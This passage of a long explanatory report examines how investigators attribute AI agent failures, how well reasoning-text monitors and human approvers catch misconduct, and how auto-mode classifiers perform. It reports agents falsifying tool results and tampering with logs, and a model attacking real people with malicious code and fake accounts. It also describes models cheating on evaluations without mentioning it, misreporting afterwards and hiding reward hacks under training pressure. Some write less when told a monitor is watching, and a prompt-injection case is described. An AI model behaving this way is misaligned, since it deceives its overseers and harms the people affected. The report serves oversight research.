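
Most of the transcripts had small gaps, and they didn't give the times of individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct those times. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool results. Wijk and colleagues found only falsifications that were small and obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler ones.

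Many transcripts also ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, itself an opaque model and the one behind the other 5% of the attackers. They made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that the agents lied in their analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed.

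Wijk and colleagues also let OpenAI remove non-public information from what they published. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some decisions about the text partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future.

According to The Decoder, METR thinks a proper investigation should go further, with outsiders examining whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would address the cause. That could take weeks or months. Anthropic has since agreed to an investigation closer to this for separate incidents involving its own models. METR initially gets eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information.

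### Replaying an incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) still had access to the model, so it could investigate in ways the Hugging Face investigators couldn't. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on 28 July 2026, during a routine cybersecurity test (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the test and acted against real people and organisations. It did so in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer (AISI, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

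Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that, in August, AISI's researchers still weren't sure when the agent understood that the people were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If it had mistaken real people for part of the exercise, clearer instructions might be enough to prevent a repeat.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, reran the situation in a simulation. As it had in July, Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but it gave invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that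 the model continued even after it repeatedly received information that the targets were real and unrelated to the test.

These results suggest that an honest mistake is a poor explanation. If the mistaken belief had been the decisive error, in Zhang and colleagues' sense, correcting it should have stopped the attack. However, the replays really were simulations, so a model that concluded its targets were simulated was right, even if its reasons were bad. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a problem with the model, whether or not its reasoning mentions a simulation.

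Anthropic also ran replays, starting from one point in the transcript. Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%, according to Kumari. The attack was therefore repeatable, and the situation alone doesn't explain it, because the other models mostly didn't attack. In this case, replacing one component and rerunning the task showed fairly clearly which one was at fault.

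The replay didn't explain what was different about Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better. Better training might have made them less willing to attack, or they might have been quicker to recognize a test. Either would produce fewer attacks in a replay, so counting attacks can't show which explanation is right.

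### Understanding the system without understanding the model

Some researchers conclude that people should worry less about the inside of the model and more about the workflow around it. Zhu and colleagues, in a paper from the Vector Institute in Toronto, want engineers to build traceability into every stage of an agent's work, from the goals it forms to how it evaluates the outcome. The aim of this approach, often called system-level interpretability, is to let someone reconstruct how information, instructions and decisions moved between agents, tools and people.

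The evidence on failure attribution supports much of this. For the insurer, it would mean storing the photographs and emails each agent received, its instructions at the time, the results from its tools, and the model version. The insurer would also have to record what the employee saw on the screen, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the employee's check was a real one. It would have to keep these records where its agents can't alter them. Some of the OpenAI agents tampered with logs they could reach, but OpenAI's main record was elsewhere.

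A record like this would often be enough to fix the workflow. It would show that the policy agent never opened the photographs, and an engineer could then require it to do so without knowing anything about the model's internals. The record would also show the manager's instruction about slow leaks, which research on the model's neurons could not uncover.

The engineer could also rerun the claim on a saved copy of the workflow. If the reading agent writes "slow leak" in 60 of 100 attempts, the customer wasn't just unlucky. She could then brighten the photograph, or remove an email that mentions an old stain, and see whether the number falls. If it drops to two without the email, she has found a cause she can act on, and it explains the failure better than the agent's own account of its reasoning would.

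But a rerun tests only the explanations that somebody proposes, so she has to think of the email first, and a model may respond to a feature of the claim that no person would consider relevant. Even a successful experiment covers only the claims she tried. To find out whether a customer's history generally overrides the photographs in the model's decisions, she would need many more experiments or some way of looking inside the model.

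## Is an agent's own account of its work reliable evidence?

An engineer can rerun an insurance claim a hundred times to find out why an agent wrote "slow leak", but most people start by reading the reasoning the agent wrote while deciding. It is in ordinary language, so a claims handler can follow it as well as an engineer can. Another AI model can also read it, and much faster. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it is typical to have one frontier agent monitor another by reviewing both its actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them.

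Models write a chain of thought because it improves their answers. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes training a reasoning model as, in effect, a search for chains of thought that lead to high-scoring answers. Ideally, training does not penalize the chain of thought itself, so a model may write things there that it would never put in a reply to a customer.

### Faithful or merely useful

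An agent's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what caused the agent's action. This differs from monitorability, which Guan, Wang and colleagues define in *Monitoring Monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict something specific about an agent's actions, such as whether they will cause harm.

Suppose the insurer's reading agent writes that the customer files claims often and that the agent should look for an exclusion, then records a slow leak. If an old stain in the photograph had already determined that finding, and the remark about frequent claims had no effect on it, the text would be unfaithful. But a monitor that read the text and held the claim for review would still have worked as intended.

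A faithful text can also be useless to a reader who can't understand it. Guan and colleagues give the example of an agent that reasons accurately in French and a monitor that doesn't understand French. Monitorability therefore depends on the monitor as well as the agent.

Guan and colleagues argue that most practical purposes don't require faithfulness. That seems right for stopping a bad refusal before it reaches the customer. It is less convincing once the refusal has gone out, because the customer then wants to know why the insurer refused the claim, and the engineer wants to fix the cause. A text good enough to raise an alarm could still give both of them the wrong reason.

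### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly compare a model's written reasoning with its computation, so they introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a common version, the model gets a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one of the options. If the model chooses that option more often with the hint, the hint must have influenced some of its answers, and faithful reasoning should mention it in those cases.

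The insurer's engineer could test the email about an old stain in the same way, by removing it. If misreadings then fall from 60 in 100 runs to 2, the email caused about 58 of the 60. If the agent's reasoning cites the email in only 15 of the original 100 runs, then for at least 43 of the misreadings the email caused, the reasoning gives some other explanation or none.

She still couldn't say which 43. An agent that writes "slow leak" without mentioning the email might be leaving out the real cause, or it might be in one of the few runs where it would have made the mistake anyway. Guan and colleagues face the same difficulty with individual runs. They released most of their test data in April 2026, and *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* added a way to filter out questions where random variation outweighs the effect of the hint.

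Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that most tests of faithfulness are limited because they use simple questions and answers. A model can follow a hint without writing out any reasoning, so it may leave the hint out simply because it didn't need to mention it. An investigator can learn little from that omission about a plan with fifty steps, which the model might be unable to carry out without writing some of it down.

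### OpenAI's evaluations

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, that measure monitorability directly. Some plant a hint or make another controlled change. In one, the agent gets a cybersecurity question and a warning that OpenAI won't deploy it if it turns out to have advanced knowledge of the subject. The monitor has to work out whether the warning changed the answer. This was easy in one run because the agent openly decided in its reasoning to pick a wrong option.

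Other evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions. If a correct answer to a maths problem requires one of two theorems, the monitor should be able to find one of them in the reasoning. The remaining evaluations use tasks whose results reveal what the agent did. For instance, if an agent passes all the tests on an impossible programming task, it must have tampered with something. One agent noted in its reasoning that its trick was arguably cheating, while another tampered without comment and told the user it had implemented the fix.

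Guan and colleagues score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = (share of real cases it flags) × (share of innocent cases it leaves alone)

A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0, and one that flips a coin scores 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. One that catches 80% of cases and flags 5% of runs without misconduct scores 0.76. Plain accuracy would be misleading, because if only 1% of runs involve misconduct, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate. In the planted-hint tests, the researchers also tell the monitor that the agent received the hint even when it didn't. This exposes monitors that would report a hint's influence in any text.

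The score can be used to compare models that misbehave at different rates, but an insurer can't work out from it how many alarms to expect. If one run in 1,000 involves misconduct, a monitor that correctly classifies 99% of runs with misconduct and 99% of runs without it scores 0.98, but raises about ten false alarms for each real one.

In almost every setting, monitors that read only the agent's reasoning did substantially better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. Monitors that saw everything generally did best. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and Guan and colleagues judged that monitors might not reliably detect misconduct from actions or short reasoning alone.

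OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can roughly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. However, the smaller model needs more computing power to do the same work, an added cost that OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". An insurer might well accept that cost for refusals but not for approvals.

Monitors did very badly on one of the tests, which checked whether a model was telling users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI also acknowledges that models may recognise that they are being tested, and that the results may not carry over to misconduct in real use. OpenAI's own models tended to score higher than the three outside models, but the comparison included only outside models whose full reasoning OpenAI could read.

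### Cheating without comment

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, is less encouraging. Agents had to hack into a simulated computer system and find a hidden sequence of characters, within set rules. The study counts an agent as cheating if it broke those rules or went outside the task, for example by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the system that ran the test. Every model cheated at least some of the time, although no one had told the agents to do so.

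When models cheated, they often didn't discuss it in their written reasoning. A separate AI monitor found the cases by reading each agent's actions along with its text. AISI had tested this monitor on cases that people had already identified, but the monitor may have missed others, so the true rates could be higher.

An agent may leave cheating unmentioned without trying to hide it. Claude Opus 4.7 adjusts how much it reasons before each action, and it rarely wrote anything before the actions that AISI counted as cheating. Looking up a solution online takes no planning. Writing "slow leak" in a claim record probably takes none either, since it is a single short action that an agent can take without writing out any reasoning first.

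When asked afterwards, the agents didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but others had considered in their reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then taken it anyway.

In experiments by OpenAI, researchers asked an agent follow-up questions after it finished a task, such as whether it had done anything sketchy. This helped monitors, especially when the original reasoning was short. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the agent wrote before replying, and the replies alone helped less. An insurer that questions its agent about a refused claim should therefore keep the reasoning behind the reply, if that reasoning is available.

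An agent can also mention an action in its reasoning but give a bad reason for it, as Mythos 5 did in the AISI incident. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies and warn that such justifications could make monitoring more difficult. A monitor that accepts the justification would allow the action, even though the action is described accurately in the text.

### Punishing the words

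If an agent's reasoning shows that it is about to cheat, training it not to reason like that can go wrong, as a simple example shows.

Suppose an agent has to write a program that passes some tests. An honest attempt passes 30% of the time, but a shortcut, such as altering the tests, always passes. Training gives one point for a pass. The developer then adds a one-point penalty whenever the agent discusses a shortcut in its reasoning.

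| What the agent does | Average score without the penalty | Average score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Makes an honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Takes the shortcut and discusses it | 1 | 0 |
| Takes the shortcut without mentioning it | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, a shortcut scores the same whether or not the agent mentions it in its reasoning. With the penalty, the unmentioned shortcut scores highest. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so if the agent already takes a few shortcuts without mentioning them, those will become more frequent. The penalty also raises the score of honest attempts relative to openly discussed shortcuts, so cheating might fall for a while, but unmentioned shortcuts still score 0.7 points more than honest attempts.

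An agent can learn to leave a shortcut out of its written reasoning without planning to deceive anyone, because training penalizes it for mentioning the shortcut but still rewards it for taking it. Penalizing the shortcut itself would be better, but the developer would have to detect it from the agent's actions, and a developer who could do that reliably would have less need for the reasoning. Penalizing the mention could still work if the shortcut were so complicated that the agent couldn't take it without writing it out.

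Evidence from a real training run supports the same conclusion. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a run in which training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking (getting a high score by a shortcut) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

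If those signs are a fair guide to the number of hacks, there were 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while those the model discussed fell only from 89 to 80, a drop that would have looked like improvement to anyone who judged the model by its vocabulary.

The run was small and wasn't part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run, where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore probably why the model in the first run stopped mentioning its hacks, although the comparison can't show how large the effect would be in a bigger model.

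Developers can cause the same problem without penalising the reasoning directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the same parts of a model often produce both its reasoning and its answers, so training the answers to look good may also make the reasoning look better. Even using the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in training could have this effect over several generations of models, because developers would keep fixing the loopholes that appear in the reasoning and miss the rest.

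### A weakening signal

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) drew on interviews with 25 experts from AI developers, government, NGOs and universities, and identified more than twenty ways people could lose the ability to oversee AI systems. AISI's summary of the report, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well on current systems but depend on features that future systems may not have.

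Written reasoning in human language is one of the features that oversight of agents depends on. Some researchers are developing models that would reason entirely in their internal state, and the experts disagreed about whether such models will replace those that reason in writing. They also disagreed about whether watching an agent's actions, and blocking or reversing the suspicious ones, would be enough to prevent harm. AISI warned that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the features it depends on.

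By December, AISI had tested recent models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The clearest example comes from mathematics problems that models had to solve without writing any working. The Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that the hardest problems earlier models could solve this way would take a strong competition student about six minutes. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes.

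Minutes of competition mathematics don't translate directly into minutes of office work, but a claims handler might need only five or ten minutes to read the burst pipe file and decide what happened. If a model can do that much work without writing anything, the insurer can't count on its written reasoning to include the step that went wrong.

OpenAI's view has also changed. In December 2025, Guan and colleagues found no material decline in monitorability over two of OpenAI's large training runs, and saw no particular reason to worry about how it changed with scale. Eleven months later, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI said it expected models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. One cause is that base models that predict text better can also do more without writing their reasoning down.

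GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can behave better while becoming harder to monitor. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra produced about half as many of the more serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra sometimes wrote much less when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading its reasoning. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained a series of actions with no written reasoning.

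This makes the good result harder to interpret. The agent may have misbehaved less, or the monitor may have had less evidence, depending on how much the warnings relied on written reasoning. OpenAI is now looking into alternatives, including monitors that use a model's internal activations.

凤凰网科技 reports that AISI still considers monitoring valuable when misconduct is difficult to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. Written reasoning was also the best evidence of why agents broke into Hugging Face.

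### Why an imperfect signal is worth keeping

Korbak and colleagues anticipated much of this in a 2025 paper with about 40 authors, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and AISI. They accepted that monitoring models' written reasoning would miss some misconduct, as every known method of oversight does, but argued that developers should still preserve the ability to monitor it.

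A model's written reasoning might reveal what it is doing for two reasons. The model may tend to write out its reasoning, though training could change that tendency. Or it may have to, because the task is too hard otherwise. Almost all leading models use a design called the transformer, which can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it produces the next piece of text. To reason for longer, the model has to write something down and read it back, so the text serves as its working memory. People can usually understand this text because the model learned to write from human language.

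Google's latest model seems to fit this account. The blogger thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, reads the company's report as showing that the model can often defeat monitoring of its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. The argument from necessity probably applies better to an elaborate fraud than to a misread photograph. It also covers fewer tasks each year, because models can do more without writing out their reasoning, as the mathematics results show.

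An agent's reasoning can still be useful evidence even when it omits more of the agent's shortcuts. Suppose an agent takes a shortcut on 10% of tasks and never mentions one it didn't take. If it leaves 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned, as at the start of Google's run, reasoning with no mention of a shortcut lowers the probability of one from 10% to 1.2%. If it leaves 36.4% unmentioned, the probability falls to 3.9%. In the second case, a monitor would still catch about 64 shortcuts in every 1,000 tasks, which the insurer would otherwise have to find some other way.

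The calculation is too generous if an agent is trying to avoid detection. The agent may leave out its worst shortcuts, and an average rate would be a poor guide to those. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model could do its harmful reasoning internally and write something innocent, giving people a false sense of safety. A plain statement of intent to cheat is therefore much stronger evidence of cheating than the lack of one is of honest work.

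They also think a developer could justify a small loss of monitorability if training a model's reasoning directly made the model much safer. They ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding what to train and release. This request has already become awkward for some of them. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports that safety researchers believe Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text, and that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote the paper that makes this request.

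An insurer has little influence over any of this, and it may not have access to the model's reasoning. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of its analysis of how models reason about cheating because it didn't have full access to their reasoning. If developers showed the reasoning to all their users, the users might notice and report problems. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend this, because developers would then have a strong incentive to train their models to make the reasoning look safe.

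## Do human supervisors catch agents' mistakes?

The employee who approves the insurer's claims only has to notice that "slow leak" is wrong, not know why an agent wrote it. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this is harder than it sounds. The paper is about industrial plants, where automation had left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed.

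Both jobs get harder as the automation improves. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent months watching may be rusty when something unusual happens, which is when the work needs the most skill. Operators also need time to understand what the plant is doing. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display where little happens. Requiring a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

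Bainbridge also saw a problem with asking a person to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do. The operator can't verify each decision in time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Opaque agents don't meet Bainbridge's condition for having people monitor the details, which is that the computer must use methods they can follow, even when other methods would be more efficient.

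### One dangerous command

By default, Claude Code used to ask users to approve commands. In August 2026, Anthropic began to replace this with "auto mode", in which another AI model (the classifier) checks the agent's actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) defends the change with an experiment on 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task and approved the agent's commands as they went. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The experiment changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command did no damage.

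Only 143 of 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's block rate stayed flat.

Adding human approval to auto mode would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers refused just six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed.

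Anthropic was justifying a product change, and the experiment probably made people look worse at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own files were at risk might read more carefully. The decline over a session may also be partly because people who approve everything quickly see more requests, and so make up more of the later results. A checker could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything, so the share of harmless actions it blocks matters too. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put that share at 0.4% for work by Anthropic employees.

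Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode. If developers kept manual approval for their riskiest work, such as changes to a live database, those sessions would contain more harm even if the approvals were useful.

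Still, users' habits outside the experiment suggest that it found a real problem. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't show what the command would do. The study gives the example of a request to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains.

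People who face too many approval requests stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. But even someone who is paying attention would miss a mistake if the request didn't show what the agent's action would do.

### Permissions and plans

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests to take a single action, according to Anthropic. This rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless, and a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if only 3% deserved refusal. It is worrying because in an experiment, after 50 requests, testers refused only about 5% of clearly dangerous commands, barely above the 3% of all requests that ordinary users refuse.

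However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Claude presents a plan at a natural stopping point, in terms the user can compare with what they wanted. It's also much easier to judge an approach than one command out of sixty.

This suggests that people put more thought into reviewing plans, but not that they find the mistakes in them. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design. A good plan also doesn't guarantee good work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. If the insurer asked its employee to approve a rule for ambiguous water damage, she might well improve it, but she wouldn't catch a photograph that the reading agent misread later.

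People can catch more mistakes in single actions when they understand the description. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as booking travel and answering email. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who decided on every action approved 40% of those seven, whereas Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands.

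The tasks were very different, though. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions, had only 18 decisions to make, and saw an unrequested action in more than a third of them. They may also have welcomed some of those actions, since 30 of 34 people approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight.

In a second group, a model handled the actions it considered safe and passed the others to the participant, including all seven that went too far. Participants approved 46% of the actions that went too far, so filtering out the routine requests didn't make them noticeably stricter about the rest.

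Yan also let people set rules in advance for categories such as spending money or deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the agent then asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two thirds of them. The share of overreach this group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower than among people who decided on every action, but participants in every group reported having a lot of control.

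### Confident misses

A supervisor can see a dangerous command on the screen, but the burst pipe refusal looked like a correct refusal. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people catch such mistakes. In the study, 36 people each supervised a coding agent through six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in some tasks and visibly failed the supplied checks in others. In the rest, it had a silent defect, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functionality.

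They found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. For 34 of the 43 they missed (79%), they had rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5. Asking the insurer's employee whether she is sure would therefore probably reveal little about whether she has missed a mistake.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did something to check the code beyond running the required checks, but often it couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's program for adding up a member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again wouldn't necessarily show this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they looked at it and still didn't see the problem.

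Knowledge of the work seemed to help. The six beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%, although both groups were small. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Unlike the insurer's employee, these participants could read the agent's code and run it with any input they liked, and they spent an average of almost six minutes even on the tasks where they missed the defect. But some said the tasks felt unimportant, and they might have tried harder at work. The fix rate also varied with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so 28 out of 71 isn't a general measure of human supervision.

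Dissanayake and colleagues also tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the next task after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. That would fit Bainbridge's account of attention, but the second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Across all the tasks, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

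Participants improved more between the two halves of the study. They fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half, then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and fixed 51% in the second. Practice may explain some of this improvement. But an insurer could easily try similar feedback by showing its employee which of her past approvals turned out to be wrong, provided that it finds out.

### Supervising by interruption

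Anthropic's usage data from February 2026 support a more favourable view of human supervisors. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual actions than beginners but interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic sees this as a change of supervision strategy. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* explains that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they already approve each step.

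If that is right, it might not matter much that few approvals are careful, because good supervisors have stopped relying on them. The experiments are compatible with this, and also suggest that approving every action is a poor use of attention.

But a count of interruptions doesn't show how many mistakes the users missed. If an agent never stops for approval, the user has to interrupt it to change anything, so an expert's interruption may serve the same purpose as a beginner's refusal to approve an action. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the trend may be users gradually setting up the product the way they like it. To show that experienced users supervise better, someone would have to plant mistakes in their sessions and count how many they stop in time.

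The February data are also out of date. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan by November 2026. A beginner who lets the agent run without approvals may now just be using the default.

### Losing the ability to supervise

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". Supervising an agent takes attention, an understanding of what it is doing, and enough skill to recognise bad work. People develop these abilities largely by doing the work themselves, and they do less of it once they have an agent. They argue that people who learn a job with an agent may never acquire the skill.

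Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could make this worse. Developers often train models on human feedback. Suppose a tired supervisor tends to approve plans that are confident and easy to skim. If a developer treats those approvals as signs of good work, training will make such plans more common without anyone intending it, and supervisors will find it even easier to approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and haven't shown that it is happening.

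Mitchell and colleagues doubt the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine gives people a page to evaluate, they argue, whereas an agent asks them to authorise an action when it is partway through carrying out a plan. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, partly because explanations can themselves encourage misplaced trust.

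The evidence for lasting damage is weaker than the evidence for short-term lapses. Anthropic's testers got worse within a session, but a break might fix that, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants got better. Neither experiment followed anyone for months. An insurer may not notice the problem for years, because its current claims handlers learned the job by deciding claims themselves. Bainbridge had the same concern about plants whose operators had once run them by hand.

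Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people should regularly do some of the work without AI, and should record their own decision before they see the agent's. They also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to check whether the supervisor is still paying attention. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. The insurer might avoid this loss of trust by telling its employee that some wrong refusals are tests, although she might then look for tests instead of reading the claims.

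### Approving consequences

Perhaps people do badly because they see only the action they are asked to approve, not the steps that led to it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request doesn't show that the file contains data the user told the agent not to send.

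They propose showing the user's original instruction, the exact action, and a statement of its combined effect, with links to the events behind it. In this case, the screen would show that the attachment came from raw invoice data and that the agent is about to send it to the auditor. These facts come from a program that tracks where each file came from, so the statement doesn't depend on the agent's account.

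To test this, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each person used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
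| The same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Organising those facts by consequence may have helped further, but the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with an interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so it could be due to chance. The consequence screen did no better than the log when the violation depended on a chain of several steps. Half of the requests were unsafe, which gave the volunteers good reason to stay alert. Someone who sees one bad request in a thousand may stop reading even the consequence statement.

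The insurer could use a screen like this for refusals. The employee would see that the refusal rests on one record of a slow leak and that the policy agent never opened the photographs, instead of a line that reads "no cover". She would then have a reason to look at the photographs. At 33 seconds per decision, a batch of forty would take about 22 minutes.

Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the summary becomes "a new point of trust". If the program misses a violation, the reviewer may still be reassured by the screen. In a separate test, the program detected 89% of 120 violations, and 86% of those that could be recognised only from earlier steps. When the researchers let it block actions without any human decision, harmful actions by one test agent fell from 52 in 120 runs to six.

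### When the checker is a model

Hossain and colleagues' program uses fixed rules to track files through a workflow, so an engineer can work out why it missed something. The program couldn't judge whether a photograph shows a burst pipe. That check requires a model like the one that misread the photograph, and the checking model is just as opaque.

Auto mode relies on such a model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't sway it towards approving an action. In an early test on 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped, the classifier let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user, for example by taking a general request to clean something up as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's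 instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The classifier did far worse in an independent test of an early version. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that deliberately left it unclear how far the agent was allowed to go. Auto mode missed 81% of the unsafe actions, partly because it didn't send the agent's edits to project files to the classifier. Among the actions the classifier did evaluate, it missed 70% of the unsafe ones and blocked 32% of the safe ones. The two results don't contradict each other, because Anthropic's 89% came from clearly dangerous commands and Anthropic has strengthened auto mode since the independent test. A wrong refusal based on a plausible record seems closer to the ambiguous tasks than to the clearly dangerous commands.

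Auto mode uses one Claude model to check another, so the checker may also share the agent's blind spots. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used Claude models both to review code and to grade the reviews, and it lists as a limitation that models can favour outputs like their own.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

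Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Auto mode returns to manual approval after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so a person who has been approving very little suddenly has to make the difficult decisions.

Bainbridge asked who would notice when an automatic alarm stopped working properly. The insurer could plant wrong refusals and count how many its checking model catches. This would show how often the model misses similar errors, but nobody could tell by inspecting the model which other errors it would miss.

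## Do explanations help people trust an AI the right amount?

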